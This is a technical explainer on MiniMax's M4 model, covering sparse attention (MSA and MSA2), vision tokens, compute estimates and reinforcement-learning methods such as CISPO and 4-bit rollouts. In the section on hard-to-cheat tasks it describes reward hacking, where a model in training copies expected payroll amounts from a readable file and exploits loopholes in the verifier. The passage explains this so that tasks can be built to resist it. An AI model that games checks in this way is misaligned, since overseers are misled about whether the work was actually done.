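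A year earlier, MiniMax had argued for keeping the active part of a model small. It wrote in M2's model card on Hugging Face that 10 billion active parameters made agents respond faster, allowed more runs on the same budget and kept delays steadier. M4 uses almost seven times as many active parameters, but its API prices are only about 2.6 times as high. M2 cost $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, according to *Open-Weights Coding Leader*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. MiniMax may be accepting a lower margin, but more efficient attention and better use of chips could also be part of why prices rose less than the active parameter count.

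### How images and video become tokens

A separate network, the vision encoder, converts images and video into lists of 7,168 numbers like those that represent text tokens. M4 then processes them with the same layers and experts as text. TrustList, a software directory and so a weak source for technical details, lists the encoder at 631 million parameters, about 1% of the parameters M4 uses for each text token. The number is plausible because M3's encoder has 32 layers, according to NVIDIA's documentation, and a standard vision network of that depth has about 630 million parameters. M4's encoder may well have the same shape.

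M3's encoder cuts an image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, called patches. For video, a patch covers the same square in consecutive frames. Hugging Face's documentation page *MiniMax-M3-VL* describes the next steps. The encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers and marks its position in time, height and width. Its layers then let the patches exchange information, much as attention does for words. Finally, a merging step combines neighbouring patches into one token, which shortens the sequence the language model has to process.

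A page of the payroll specification takes about 667 tokens as text, but a photograph of it could take several times as many. NVIDIA lists M3's maximum image size as 2,016 by 2,016 pixels. An image that size makes 144 × 144 = 20,736 patches, or 5,184 tokens if the encoder merges them in groups of four, a common setting. If M4 works the same way, all 75 pages would fill 39% of its context window as full-size images, compared with 5% as text. An image of 336 by 336 pixels would take only 144 tokens, but small print on it may be unreadable.

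Image tokens then pass through the router like any others, but they don't have to use the same number of experts. Each text token uses four, so the figure of 66 billion active parameters may not hold for images.

### Training with images from the start

MiniMax calls M4 natively multimodal. Its first large model with vision, MiniMax-VL-01, was instead adapted from a finished text model. According to *MiniMax-01*, the company attached a vision encoder with 303 million parameters through a small connecting network, then trained the combination further on 512 billion tokens of images and text. This takes less compute than training a new model from scratch and starts with the text model's existing abilities. But that model's internal representations were learned from text, and the connecting network has to map images into them. Further training can change these representations, at the risk of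 damaging what the model already does well.

MiniMax says it trained M3 on mixed text, images and video "from the very first step", and that this fused meaning across the three more deeply. NVIDIA's documentation describes M3's language part as an "M2.7 backbone", which probably refers to the general design. The phrase could also mean that, contrary to MiniMax's account, vision was added to a finished text model, but this is unlikely because M3 has fewer layers than M2.7 and almost twice as many parameters.

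Early mixing could plausibly help with tasks that depend on both text and images, such as operating a computer from screenshots, because the experts develop while training on both. However, compute used for images is not available for text. To test whether the benefit outweighs this loss, MiniMax would have to train two models of the same size on the same data, one with images throughout and one with images only at the end. Comparing M3 or M4 with MiniMax-VL-01 cannot replace this test, because the models also differ in size, attention and training data.

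### What users can send to M4

Artificial Analysis lists text and images as M4's inputs, while TrustList also lists video. This may be because Artificial Analysis tests models through their APIs, while TrustList took its specifications from MiniMax's launch page, which describes the model itself. A company can build a model that handles video without accepting video from customers, so TrustList's entry is good evidence that M4 can process video, but not that the API accepts it.

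Customers can send M4 text and images. It is unclear whether they can also upload video, but they could extract the frames and send them as images. This would omit the sound, which is not a listed input anyway, and might lose some information about motion, because patches from separate images don't extend over time.

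## Sparse attention over a million tokens, and how it was tested

A million tokens can hold a company's employment contracts, union agreements and payroll code in a single request. M4 can process this much text because it uses a version of MSA, the sparse attention method from M3, in which each layer attends to only a small part of the text for each token. MiniMax compared MSA with full attention on a smaller model, then changed it in four ways for M4.

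### What full attention would cost

With full attention, each of the 128 query heads in an M4 layer would compute the dot product of its 256-number query with every earlier key, then take a weighted sum of the earlier values, which have 192 numbers each. This takes 896 operations per head for each earlier token, or 7.8 million across all heads and layers. The rest of the model uses 132 billion operations per token, regardless of the text's length.

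| Length of text | Earlier tokens, on average | Full attention, operations per token | Compared with the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 25,000 | 195 billion | 1.5 times |
| 200,000 | 100,000 | 780 billion | 6 times |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 3,900 billion | 30 times |

At a million tokens, 97% of the arithmetic would go into attention.

Memory would run out too. If each head had its own keys and values, one user's million tokens would take 3.9 terabytes at 8 bits per number, more than the model's weights. Many models therefore use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. With four sets per layer and 128 numbers in each key and value, the cache would shrink to 70 GB, still half the HBM of a Huawei 950DT. During decoding, the chips would have to read all 70 GB for every token they write. At M4's measured speed of 146 tokens per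 second, they would read 10 terabytes per second for a single user.

### How MSA chooses what to read

MSA adds a small index branch to each attention layer, used only to select parts of the text. The main branch then applies ordinary attention to those parts. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* describes the procedure for a model with 64 query heads in four groups, with each group sharing one set of keys and values.

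The index branch gives every token one extra key, *k*ⁱᵈˣ. For the token that the layer is processing, it also computes one extra query per group, *q*ⁱᵈˣ. It compares this query with the index key of every earlier token *j*:

*s*ⱼ = *q*ⁱᵈˣ·*k*ⁱᵈˣⱼ / √*d*

MSA divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens and gives each block the score of its highest-scoring token. Each group keeps the 16 highest-scoring blocks, always including the one that contains the current token. The group's 16 query heads then attend to the tokens in those blocks, at most 2,048, using the same formula as full attention.

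The payroll specification has 391 such blocks, about five per page. When the model processes "holidays" in the user's question, one group might select the block on page 52 with the overtime rule, while another selects the block on page 9 with the list of holidays. Because a block's score comes from its best token, one relevant word is enough for the block to be selected, even if the other 127 tokens are unrelated.

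A small change in an index score usually leaves the 16 chosen blocks the same, so the index branch can't learn from the model's ordinary training objective. MiniMax therefore added a second objective that compares *P*, the main branch's attention weights averaged over a group's heads, with *P*ⁱᵈˣ, the weights that the index scores would produce.

error = Σⱼ *P*ⱼ ln(*P*ⱼ / *P*ⁱᵈˣⱼ)

The error is zero if the two match. The researchers use it to train only the index branch. When they also used it to train the rest of the model, training sometimes broke down within a few hundred steps. Even in stable runs, scores on short tasks gradually fell. The paper's explanation is that the model could reduce the error by simplifying its own attention, making that attention easier for the index branch to imitate.

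MiniMax also starts with a warm-up period in which the main branch reads everything while the index branch learns from it. After that, the error covers only the tokens in the chosen blocks. If the index branch fails to choose a relevant block, the main branch never reads it, so the error doesn't reflect the mistake. The index branch has to learn to avoid such misses from the warm-up and from similar blocks that it did choose.

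### The comparison with full attention

MiniMax tested MSA by training three versions of a 109-billion-parameter model, with 6 billion parameters active, on text, images and video. Each version had a budget of 3 trillion tokens. The first used full grouped-query attention throughout. The second used MSA after a warm-up of 40 billion tokens. The third used full attention for 2.6 trillion tokens, then MSA for the last 400 billion.

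| Test | Full attention | MSA from the start | Switched to MSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| MMMU (questions about images) | 46.8 | 45.9 | 44.5 |
| VisualWebBench (reading web pages) | 55.6 | 68.4 | 59.4 |

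The model that used MSA from the start beat full attention on 24 of 30 benchmarks, and the model that switched to MSA later did so on 14. The paper's claim that MSA performs on a par with full attention is fair for these tests, but some of the gains are suspiciously large. Reading less of the input should not by itself raise a model's score on understanding web pages by 13 points, so the training runs probably differed in other ways too. Differences this large could easily hide a real loss of a point or two from MSA.

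For longer texts, MiniMax trained the switched model on another 140 billion tokens and compared it with full attention again:

| Test at 128,000 tokens | Full attention | Switched to MSA |
|---|---|---|
| HELMET, overall | 46.5 | 45.9 |
| HELMET, ranking and using retrieved documents | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| HELMET, learning from examples in the input | 70.4 | 72.8 |
| RULER, overall | 72.0 | 72.1 |
| RULER, finding hidden items | 96.6 | 98.9 |
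| RULER, answering questions | 47.8 | 46.8 |

MSA found hidden items slightly more often but did slightly worse at ranking documents and answering questions. The paper suggests longer training, a better scoring method or reading more blocks to close the remaining gap in long-context retrieval.

These tests stop at 128,000 tokens, which is their main limitation. MSA reads 1.6% of the text for each group of heads at that length, but only 0.2% at a million tokens, where the index branch has to find the relevant blocks among eight times as many.

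The paper's best-known number, a 28.4-fold reduction in attention compute, does apply to a million tokens, but it is a calculation. For a text of *N* tokens, the paper gives these costs per layer:

full attention = 2 × 64 × 128 × *N*²

MSA = 4 × 128 × *N*² + 4 × 64 × 128 × 2,048 × *N*

MSA's computation consists of the index branch and the main branch. If the index branch's keys also have 128 numbers, full attention takes 28.4 times as much computation as MSA at *N* = 1,048,576. The index branch accounts for 89% of MSA's computation because it still compares every token with every earlier one. Even if the main branch took no computation, the ratio could not exceed 32.

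On Nvidia's H800 chips, MiniMax measured attention at a million tokens as 14.2 times faster in prefill and 7.6 times faster in decoding. These gains are smaller than the calculated gain because it takes time to choose blocks and collect them from across memory. MiniMax reported that M3 was more than 9 times faster in prefill and more than 15 times faster in decoding than its previous model. The paper compared two kinds of attention with the same number of heads, so its results are a better measure of MSA's own effect.

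MiniMax also tested whether choosing blocks works better than following a fixed rule. In a smaller model, it replaced the index branch with a rule to read the first block and the most recent tokens, up to the same total. This version predicted the text of agent tasks less accurately than MSA throughout training. The result agrees with the company's experience with sliding windows in M2.

### The four changes in MSA2

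In M4, all 128 query heads in a layer share one key–value head. The layer stores one list of 256 numbers per token and uses it as both key and value. The MSA test model stored 1,024 numbers per token (a 128-number key and a 128-number value for each of four groups), so M4 needs a quarter of the space.

Using one list of numbers as both key and value complicates the encoding of word order. Models commonly mark a token's position by rotating parts of its key by an angle that depends on the position. The rotation helps when comparing keys with queries, but the layer would have to undo it before adding up the values, which causes rounding errors at low precision. MSA2 therefore rotates only 64 of the 256 numbers and uses the other 192 as the value.

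MSA2 selects 128 blocks of 16 tokens each, whereas MSA selected 16 blocks of 128, so the total is still 2,048 tokens. If a layer needs one sentence from each of 100 contracts, MSA2 can fetch a block from every contract. In MSA, each group of heads could fetch at most 16 blocks, and all four groups together at most 64, with a lot of irrelevant text in each block.

MiniMax's earlier experiments give only weak support for this change. With the total held constant, reducing MSA's blocks from 128 tokens to 32 raised the RULER score at 32,000 tokens from 64.6 to 66.1, but lowered it at 8,000 tokens from 73.8 to 72.5. Elsewhere the paper calls scores of 61.5 and 65.8 on the 32,000-token test comparable, so a 1.5-point difference means little. The change also has a hardware motive, because at 8 bits per number a block of 16 tokens takes up exactly 4 kilobytes, the size of one page on the solid-state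 drives that hold most of M4's cache, as *MiniMax M4 출시* notes.

Small blocks used to be inefficient because a chip did too little work with each block it loaded. The MSA paper estimates that processing one query at a time allows about one operation per byte for each head sharing a key, or about 16 in its test model. Processing one block at a time, for all the queries that selected it, allowed about 85 operations per byte, but only because the blocks were large. In M4, 128 heads share each key, so the chip has plenty of work even with a small block.

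The index branch in MSA2 combines every four consecutive index keys into one, using learned weights. This cuts comparisons and index-key storage to a quarter. The main branch still reads the uncompressed tokens. MiniMax also gave the index branch 16 query heads, up from four in the MSA test model. With four times as many queries and a quarter as many keys, the index does about as much arithmetic per layer as before.

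M4 chooses the blocks for each layer two layers in advance, so chips can fetch them during the intervening computation instead of waiting for them. But the choice relies on an earlier version of the token's list of numbers. If the next two layers change which parts of the text are relevant to the token, the fetched blocks may be less suitable.

The change to a single key–value head also affects how blocks are chosen. In MSA, each group of heads chose its own blocks. *Flash-MSA* (Nanduru, 2026), an account of an independent implementation, lists this as a main difference from DeepSeek's sparse attention. Nanduru expected separate choices to make attention more expressive, because different heads tend to attend to different tokens. MiniMax's own plots support this, as the four groups chose different distant parts of the text.

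MSA2 selects tokens more precisely than MSA did, but it selects one set for all 128 heads, as DeepSeek's method does. Although both versions have a budget of 2,048 tokens, MSA applied it separately to each of its four groups of heads. Together, the groups could read up to 8,192 different tokens per layer, four times as many as MSA2 can.

### A million tokens in M4

The table compares the two versions at a million tokens. For MSA it uses the heads of the test model but M4's 68 layers.

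| | MSA | MSA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks in the text | 7,813 | 62,500 |
| Blocks chosen per layer | 16 for each of four groups | 128 for all heads |
| Different tokens read per layer | 2,048 to 8,192 | 2,048 |
| Share of the text | 0.2% to 0.8% | 0.2% |
| KV cache at 8 bits | 69.6 GB | 17.4 GB |

The size of M4's cache follows from the numbers in the technical report:

1,000,000 tokens × 68 layers × 256 numbers × 1 byte = 17.4 GB

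The 50,000-token payroll specification needs only 0.87 GB. If the compressed index keys also take 8 bits per number, they add an eighth, or 2.2 GB for a million tokens. Eight users with a million tokens each would fill a 950DT's memory even without the model's weights.

M4's whole KV cache is about 3.5 times smaller than M3's. The fourfold reduction given in the launch announcement is correct for each layer, but M4 has 68 layers and M3 had 60.

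Reading 2,048 tokens takes 16 billion operations per token across all layers, an eighth of what the rest of the model needs. The index branch, which finds those tokens, needs an average of 35 billion operations per token over a million-token text. The total is 51 billion, a 77th of the 3,900 billion that full attention needs. If MiniMax had not compressed the index keys, the index alone would need 139 billion operations per token, more than the rest of the model.

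The index also accounts for most of the memory traffic during decoding. For each token it generates, M4 reads about 36 MB of selected keys and values, but up to 2.2 GB of index keys.

MSA2 therefore postpones the problem of quadratic growth without solving it. At ten million tokens, the index would need 350 billion operations per token. *Block Sparse Attention with Log-Linear Complexity* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, PISA, that avoids scoring every block. PISA groups neighbouring blocks into larger ones, groups those again, and so on. It then scores the largest blocks, keeps the best few, splits each in two and repeats. PISA's smallest blocks hold 64 tokens each, so a million tokens make 15,625 of them. If PISA kept 16 blocks at each level, it would score only about 320 candidates.

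In the paper's experiments, PISA matched ordinary block selection on commonsense reasoning and did better on retrieval. But PISA also scores the smallest blocks from their original keys, while the comparison method uses an average key for each block, so some of the improvement may come from better scoring. The search also risks rejecting a large block early and losing everything inside it.

### What the speed figures measure

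The launch announcement puts the improvement in throughput over MSA at 4.48 times for prefill and 8 times for decoding. This sounds as though M4 reads and writes that much faster. In fact the numbers come from a test of the attention kernel, the program that applies attention once the blocks have been chosen. According to *MiniMax M4 출시*, the test left out the index branch and the selection of blocks. It compared operations per second, with each method using its own number of heads:

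| Attention kernel, MSA = 1 | MSA2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Training, forward pass (16 bits) | 3.98 | 3.57 |
| Training, backward pass (16 bits) | 1.54 | 0.96 |
| Prefill (8 bits) | 4.48 | 3.26 |
| Decoding (8 bits) | 8.00 | 6.30 |

Training computes the model's predictions in the forward pass and how to change the parameters in the backward pass. Leiphone's *中国模型的大规模 RL 终于跑通了*, an article on the technical report, also describes the two training results as kernel tests.

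MSA2 does more work per token, so its gain in tokens per second is smaller than its gain in operations per second. It has 128 heads, twice as many as the model in the MSA paper, and its keys are twice as long. It therefore needs 3.5 times as many operations for each token it reads. If MiniMax used the paper's version of MSA in this test, the new kernel would process a token about 2.3 times as fast in decoding and 1.3 times as fast in prefill, but the backward pass would take more than twice as long.

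The kernel also accounts for only about 9% of M4's arithmetic at a million tokens, so even a kernel that took no time would barely speed up prefill. The gain in decoding is more useful because a chip reads each key once and uses it for 128 heads. But the test did not cover the index keys, which the chip must also read.

These results are good evidence that MSA2 uses chips more efficiently than MSA. MSA2's modest lead over DeepSeek's kernel is also informative, because both were measured with the same test. Determining M4's overall speed requires measuring the complete system.

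### Does M4 find what it needs?

A model can accept a million tokens and still fail to use most of the relevant information in them. MiniMax's announcement gives memory and speed figures for MSA2, but no figures for recall at different lengths. The company had published recall scores at 128,000 tokens for M1.

None of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's independent Intelligence Index is dedicated to recall from long texts. M4 took in 13.9 billion tokens during those tests, but this does not necessarily mean it worked with long texts, because text is counted again each time it is resent. In the 50-step payroll session, resending the history brought the input to almost 5 million tokens, although the context never exceeded 150,000.

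Outsiders could test recall now, since a million-token prompt costs 80 cents. A useful test would hide several facts at different depths in the text and ask questions that require combining them. It would also include many similar passages, because finding one country's overtime clause among 500 nearly identical ones is much harder than finding a single odd sentence in an unrelated text.

M4 can read more than 0.2% of the text because each layer chooses blocks again for every token the model writes. If no two layers chose the same block, M4 could read 139,000 different tokens, 14% of the text, for a single output token. In practice the choices overlap, so it reads fewer. M4 can also find the definition on page 30, write it down in its reasoning, and then use it to look for the rule on page 52. How reliably this works depends on how well the index ranks the blocks.

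### How block selection misses relevant text

*Lost in a Few Heads* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) examines this ranking in several models with sparse attention. It uses a RULER test in which the model must find one item in a text made up entirely of similar-looking items. The main models have about 8 billion parameters and can run with either sparse or full attention on the same weights, so any difference in results comes from which tokens the attention covers.

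To find the cause of errors, they replaced the model's selection of blocks with an ideal one. They computed how much attention each block would receive under full attention and chose the blocks with the most, without increasing the number of blocks selected. They also identified three heads with unusually poor selection and let only those read everything.

| What the model reads | InfLLM-V2-8B, 32,000 tokens | MiniCPM4.1-8B, 64,000 tokens |
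|---|---|---|
| Blocks from its own selector | 63.1% | 54.1% |
| The same number of blocks, ideally chosen | 95.3% | 97.5% |
| Everything in the three poor heads | 96.0% | 97.5% |
| Everything in all other heads | 65.2% | 61.8% |
| Everything in all heads | 97.8% | 97.1% |

With ideal block selection, the model did almost as well as with full attention, so the budget was large enough. The selector had ranked the right block too low, and nearly all of the drop in performance came from three heads. Switching all the other heads to full attention hardly helped.

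These selectors score blocks from averages of neighbouring keys, and an average can hide one important token. If one token in a block of 16 scores 12 and the others score 0, the average is 0.75. A block in which all 16 tokens score 1 has a higher average, so the selector ranks it higher. Yet full attention would give the first block about 3,700 times as much weight, because it weights each token by the exponential of its score.

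Zhang and Chen cite MSA but did not test it. MSA should be less vulnerable because it uses a block's highest score, which in this example is 12 for the first block and 1 for the second. DeepSeek's method, which scores tokens individually, showed no such loss in Zhang and Chen's tests.

MSA2 brings some averaging back because it combines four index keys into one. With equal weights, the important token and its three neighbours would score 3, and a block with four neighbouring tokens that score 4 each would rank higher. This error is much smaller than the one from averaging over a whole block, and the learned weights may reduce it further. M4 also chooses 128 blocks, so it can include the right one even if that block ranks well below the top. But when the index misses a block, all 128 heads in the layer miss it, whereas in MSA another group might have found it.

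The three repairs that Zhang and Chen tested need no retraining, but they would suit M4 to different degrees:

- **Full attention in the poor heads.** In the smaller models this kept 84% to 89% of the time that sparse attention saves before the first output token. M4's heads share one selection, so the whole layer would have to read everything. At the end of a million-token text, a single such layer would need 115 billion operations per token, almost as many as the rest of the model, and it would have to fetch its entire cache from the solid-state drives.
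- **More precise scoring.** This repair ranks blocks with a copy of the keys stored at 4 bits per number and leaves the number of blocks unchanged. For one of M4's layers, the copy would take 128 MB at a million tokens. If all 128 heads took part in the scoring, it would add up to 66 billion operations per token.
- **More blocks in the affected layers.** At 32,000 tokens this worked about as well as the other repairs, because the right block usually ranked just outside the budget. In M4, raising the number from 128 to 512 in one layer would add only 0.7 billion operations per token and at most 1.5 MB of data to fetch.

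Reading more blocks would therefore be the easiest fix for M4, as long as the relevant ones rank just below the cutoff. Once the weights are public, it would also be a good way to test the index. If M4 answered more questions about a million-token text correctly with 512 blocks per layer than with 128, the index must have been ranking relevant blocks too low.

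## Training experiments with reinforcement learning in 28 domains

M4's sparse attention makes long agent sessions practical, and MiniMax used RL to train the model on such sessions. MiniMax started with a base model already trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), trained separate copies on different kinds of task, then merged their skills into a single model. The launch announcement refers to 28 domains, but Leiphone describes 28 task tracks in at least seven domains, so several copies may have been trained on different kinds of programming, for example.

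Separate training lets each track have its own tasks, software and scoring rules. The specialists don't need to exchange data while they train, so MiniMax could run them in parallel on several clusters with different chips. It could also add a field such as tax law by training a 29th specialist from the same base. 凤凰网科技 quotes Yan as saying that development speeds up when professionals from a field can work on the model itself instead of only supplying data or tests.

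Each specialist learns only from its own track, and some of what it learns may be lost in the merger. A single RL run on all 28 tracks, with the same total compute, would show whether splitting them produces a better model or mainly makes the work easier to organise. The merging experiments that Leiphone reports don't show this, because they compare the merged model with the specialists.

### How much compute the training took

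The usual estimate for pre-training is:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Processing a token takes two operations per active parameter, and working out how the parameters should change takes about four more. For M4, that is 396 billion operations per token, or 4 × 10²³ per trillion tokens. If MiniMax trained M4 on 30 trillion tokens, pre-training would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, and RL, at 20% of that, 2.4 × 10²⁴.

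In RL the model generates each token and then trains on it, which takes about eight operations per active parameter, compared with six in pre-training. A fifth of the pre-training compute is therefore enough for about 15% as many tokens. In this example that is 4.5 trillion tokens, or 160 billion per track if divided equally.

This assumes that MiniMax counts compute in operations. If it counts chip-hours instead, the RL covered fewer tokens, because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory when a model generates text.

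The launch announcement also says that RL and evaluation make up 30–40% of the company's research and development compute. M4's RL used 20% as much compute as its pre-training, or a sixth of the two combined. The company-wide share is larger because it includes evaluation, and probably also experiments and failed runs that did not contribute directly to M4.

Early versions of M4 helped to build training data, adjust RL runs, improve the infrastructure and monitor training for their successors. According to 凤凰网科技, this work used about 15% of the compute for post-training research. That figure doesn't measure how much their help sped up the research.

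### Producing tasks that are hard to cheat

Every track needs a steady supply of tasks that software can score. Leiphone reports that MiniMax produces them with a system called MSynth, which divides each task into three parts: a query that states the goal, a world in which the agent works, and a verifier that checks the result.

For the payroll program, the query might be to find out why night-shift workers get too little holiday pay, and to fix it. The world would be a sandbox with the code, a database and the specification. The verifier would run the repaired program for 40 invented employees and compare their pay with the correct amounts.

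A faulty verifier is especially harmful in RL because training reinforces whatever passes. Suppose the correct amounts are in a file that the agent can open. If 2% of attempts repair the program and 6% copy the amounts from the file, three-quarters of the passing attempts reinforce copying.

MiniMax tries to remove such tasks with an automated process called Mill. An author builds each task, a solver attempts it independently, and a reviewer checks the result. They look for verifiers that accept poor work, reject valid solutions or leave a loophole. For example, a verifier is too loose if it only checks whether the payroll program runs, and too strict if it requires a particular function name.

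The solver should be good at exposing verifiers that are too strict, since it isn't given the author's intended solution. Loopholes are harder to find because the solver may never look for one, while a model in RL makes many attempts and needs to find it only once. If the author, solver and reviewer are versions of the same model, they may also miss the same flaws.

MiniMax looks for MSynth tasks in real work and writes others for skills in which the model is weak. It also turns failures from live agent sessions into new tasks and, with permission, reconstructs saved workspaces. Using these failures and workspaces should make the training more like customers' actual work than a fixed set of exercises would.

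Tasks also have to get harder as the model improves. In the kind of RL that MiniMax uses, the model attempts each task several times, and training compares the attempts. Suppose two of eight attempts to repair the payroll program pass. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each attempt's advantage, *A*, is its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. This gives 1.73 for the successes and −0.58 for the failures, so training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

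### How CISPO limits each token's influence

The model that generated an attempt is usually a little older than the model that training is now adjusting. For each token, the ratio *r* measures how much the two differ:

*r* = probability under the current model / probability under the model that wrote the token

CISPO, the algorithm that MiniMax introduced with M1 and kept for M4, multiplies each token's influence by this ratio but limits how large it can get. Training maximises:

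(1 / *T*) Σᵢ Σₜ sg[min(*r*ᵢₜ, *c*)] × *A*ᵢ × ln π(*y*ᵢₜ)

Here *y*ᵢₜ is token *t* of attempt *i*, π is the current model's probability for that token, *A*ᵢ is the attempt's advantage, *c* is the cap and *T* is the total number of tokens across all attempts. The "stop gradient" operator, sg, makes training treat the capped ratio as a fixed number and change the model only through ln π.

PPO, the best-known algorithm of this family, instead maximises the smaller of two quantities for each token:

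min(*r* × *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*)

The clip function keeps *r* between the two limits. Once *r* has passed the limit in the direction that the advantage favours, this expression no longer changes with the model's parameters, so the token has no effect on training. CISPO keeps the token and limits its weight. The table compares the two with ε = 0.2 and *c* = 2:

| Ratio *r* | Advantage *A* | Token's weight in PPO | In CISPO |
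|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | +1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose that during a successful repair the model writes "Wait" and then identifies a mistake. The word had a probability of 2% when the model wrote it. Earlier updates from the same batch have raised this to 6%, so *r* is 3 and PPO excludes the word from the batch's remaining updates.

CISPO gives it a weight of 2. Increasing the raw score from which the model calculates the word's probability raises ln π at a rate of 1 − 0.06 = 0.94, so the push on the score is 2 × 1 × 0.94 = 1.88. If training moves the score by 0.05 times the push, and the scores of all other words stay the same, the probability of "Wait" rises from 6% to 6.6%. (In practice, training changes parameters that many words share, so the other scores move too.)

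MiniMax designed CISPO with rare words such as "Wait" and "However" in mind. It explained in M1's paper that these words often mark the point where a line of reasoning changes direction, and that PPO-style clipping removed them from training after the first update. In an experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics without tools, CISPO reached the same score as DAPO, a competing algorithm, in half as many training steps. This is only indirect evidence of how well CISPO trains agents that work for hours.

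Dividing by *T* also matters for long tasks. Some algorithms average over each attempt first, so a token in a 100,000-token attempt counts a tenth as much as one in a 10,000-token attempt. CISPO gives both the same weight if their ratios and advantages are equal.

### Why 4-bit numbers can erase what the model learned

Much of the time in RL goes to generating attempts, called rollouts. To speed this up, MiniMax used 4-bit numbers in M4's RL. The weights take 5.48 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 1.37 terabytes at 4 bits, so chips read much less data for each token.

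Some parts of a model can use more bits. LMSYS (2026), a research group that develops software for running language models, calculated that experts hold 97.8% of the parameters in DeepSeek-V3, so compressing only the experts achieves most of the memory savings. In M4 the share is almost 99%. With the experts at 4 bits and everything else at 16, the model's weights would take about 1.42 terabytes.

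Alibaba's Qwen team reported rollouts up to 5.4 times faster with its own 4-bit method, TRACE, according to 机器之心's *FP4 W/A+FP4 KV的强化学习也能「又快又稳」* (2026). A whole RL run speeds up less, by 2.3 times if rollouts originally take 70% of the time.

Rounding errors make 4‑bit training difficult. Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* gives the example of a format that can represent 3 and 4 but nothing between them. This format stores 3.2 as 3, and such errors accumulate over many layers and training steps.

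RL's small updates create another problem. A common 4-bit format has only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, positive or negative, multiplied by a scale shared by a small block of parameters. The training software keeps a more precise master copy of the parameters and rounds it to 4 bits for the rollouts.

Suppose a parameter in the master copy has the value 2, and one RL step raises it to 2.004. Ordinary rounding turns this back into 2, so the model that generates the next attempts has not changed. It would take 125 such steps to reach 2.5, which rounds to 3.

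Stochastic rounding chooses between the two neighbouring values at random, with odds that depend on the distance. It turns 2.004 into 3 with a probability of 0.4% and into 2 with a probability of 99.6%. The average is right:

0.004 × 3 + 0.996 × 2 = 2.004

Stochastic rounding hardly helps a single parameter, since the result is always 2 or 3. But a layer adds up thousands of products. Suppose 7,168 parameters each rise from 2 to 2.004, and each multiplies an input of 1. Their sum should rise by 28.7. With ordinary rounding it doesn't rise at all. With stochastic rounding about 29 of the parameters jump from 2 to 3, so the sum rises by 28.7 on average, typically give or take 5. Real updates point in different directions, which makes the random error larger relative to the change in the sum, but the error still averages zero.

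MiniMax used stochastic rounding when copying parameters to the 4-bit model. Leiphone reports that MiniMax also used an alternative, starting the master copy from the high-precision version of the base model. This probably works for a similar reason. If the master copy started from 4-bit values, every parameter would be exactly at one of those values, far from the point where rounding switches to a neighboring value. High-precision parameters are scattered between the 4-bit values, so where those values are 1 apart, a rise of 0.004 pushes about 0.4% of the parameters past a switching point, the same share as with stochastic rounding.

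Both methods leave some difference between the model that writes the attempts and the model in training. Rounding can make a tiny difference large, since a parameter of 2.499 rounds to 2 and one of 2.501 rounds to 3. M1's training had already stalled because two programs computed different probabilities for the same tokens. CISPO's cap limits the damage from the tokens whose probabilities differ most, but it can't restore an update that rounding has erased.

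MiniMax also used two algorithms to update the parameters. Muon adjusts the large tables in the model's layers, and AdamW adjusts the rest, including the tables that convert tokens to and from numbers. AdamW divides each gradient (the direction and strength of the desired change) by its recent typical size plus a small constant. If the constant is very small, even a tiny gradient produces a full-sized step. For a gradient of 10⁻¹⁰, a constant of 10⁻¹⁵ barely changes the step, while one of 10⁻⁸ shrinks it to 1% of its full size.

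MiniMax set the constant to 10⁻¹⁵ for M1 because most gradients were tiny and it wanted them to affect the parameter updates. For M4, it changed the constant to stop weak gradients from slowly moving the parameters during long runs.

### Penalising long reasoning and extra turns together

A model can waste compute in RL by reasoning too long, so developers often subtract a penalty for reasoning tokens from its score. With agents this can backfire, because the model thinks less at each step, makes more mistakes and needs more steps to correct them.

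In the payroll session, the model took 50 steps and wrote 1,000 tokens at each. If a penalty on reasoning reduced this to 800 tokens per step but raised the number of steps to 70, the model would write 56,000 tokens instead of 50,000. The input would grow more, from 4.95 million to 7.85 million tokens. At M4's foreign prices, the session would cost 70 cents instead of 51.

MiniMax therefore penalised both reasoning tokens and turns. It also measured length relative to other attempts at the same task. If a fixed penalty reaches its maximum at 100,000 tokens, attempts of 120,000 and 200,000 tokens receive the same penalty, so training does not favour the shorter one. A relative penalty would still be larger for the longer attempt.

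The company tried the joint penalty on DeepSWE, a software engineering test. Total output fell by about 20%, and the model took clearly fewer turns, though it wrote more in each one. It also did better on the tasks at different levels of reasoning effort, so the reduction in output did not come from giving up early.

This evidence is useful because it counts total output as well as success, but it covers only programming, where an extra turn is often a failed test that better planning could have avoided. In research or customer service, an extra turn may be a question the agent ought to ask, and the same penalty could discourage such questions. The result is also for all the changes together, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty on turns and how much from the relative measure.

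M4 still reasons at length. In a review, 橘AI complained that even a web page took the model ten minutes or more.

### Merging the specialists into one model

After RL, MiniMax had specialists that were good at different tasks. It combined them by multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The student, which becomes the final model, attempts a task itself. The specialist for that domain then reads the attempt and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token in the same place. The signal for a token *y* is:

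signal = ln π_specialist(*y*) − ln π_student(*y*)

If the student has a 50% probability of opening the wrong file and the specialist 10%, the signal is ln(0.1 / 0.5) = −1.61, and training makes this choice less likely. If the probabilities are swapped, the signal is +1.61.

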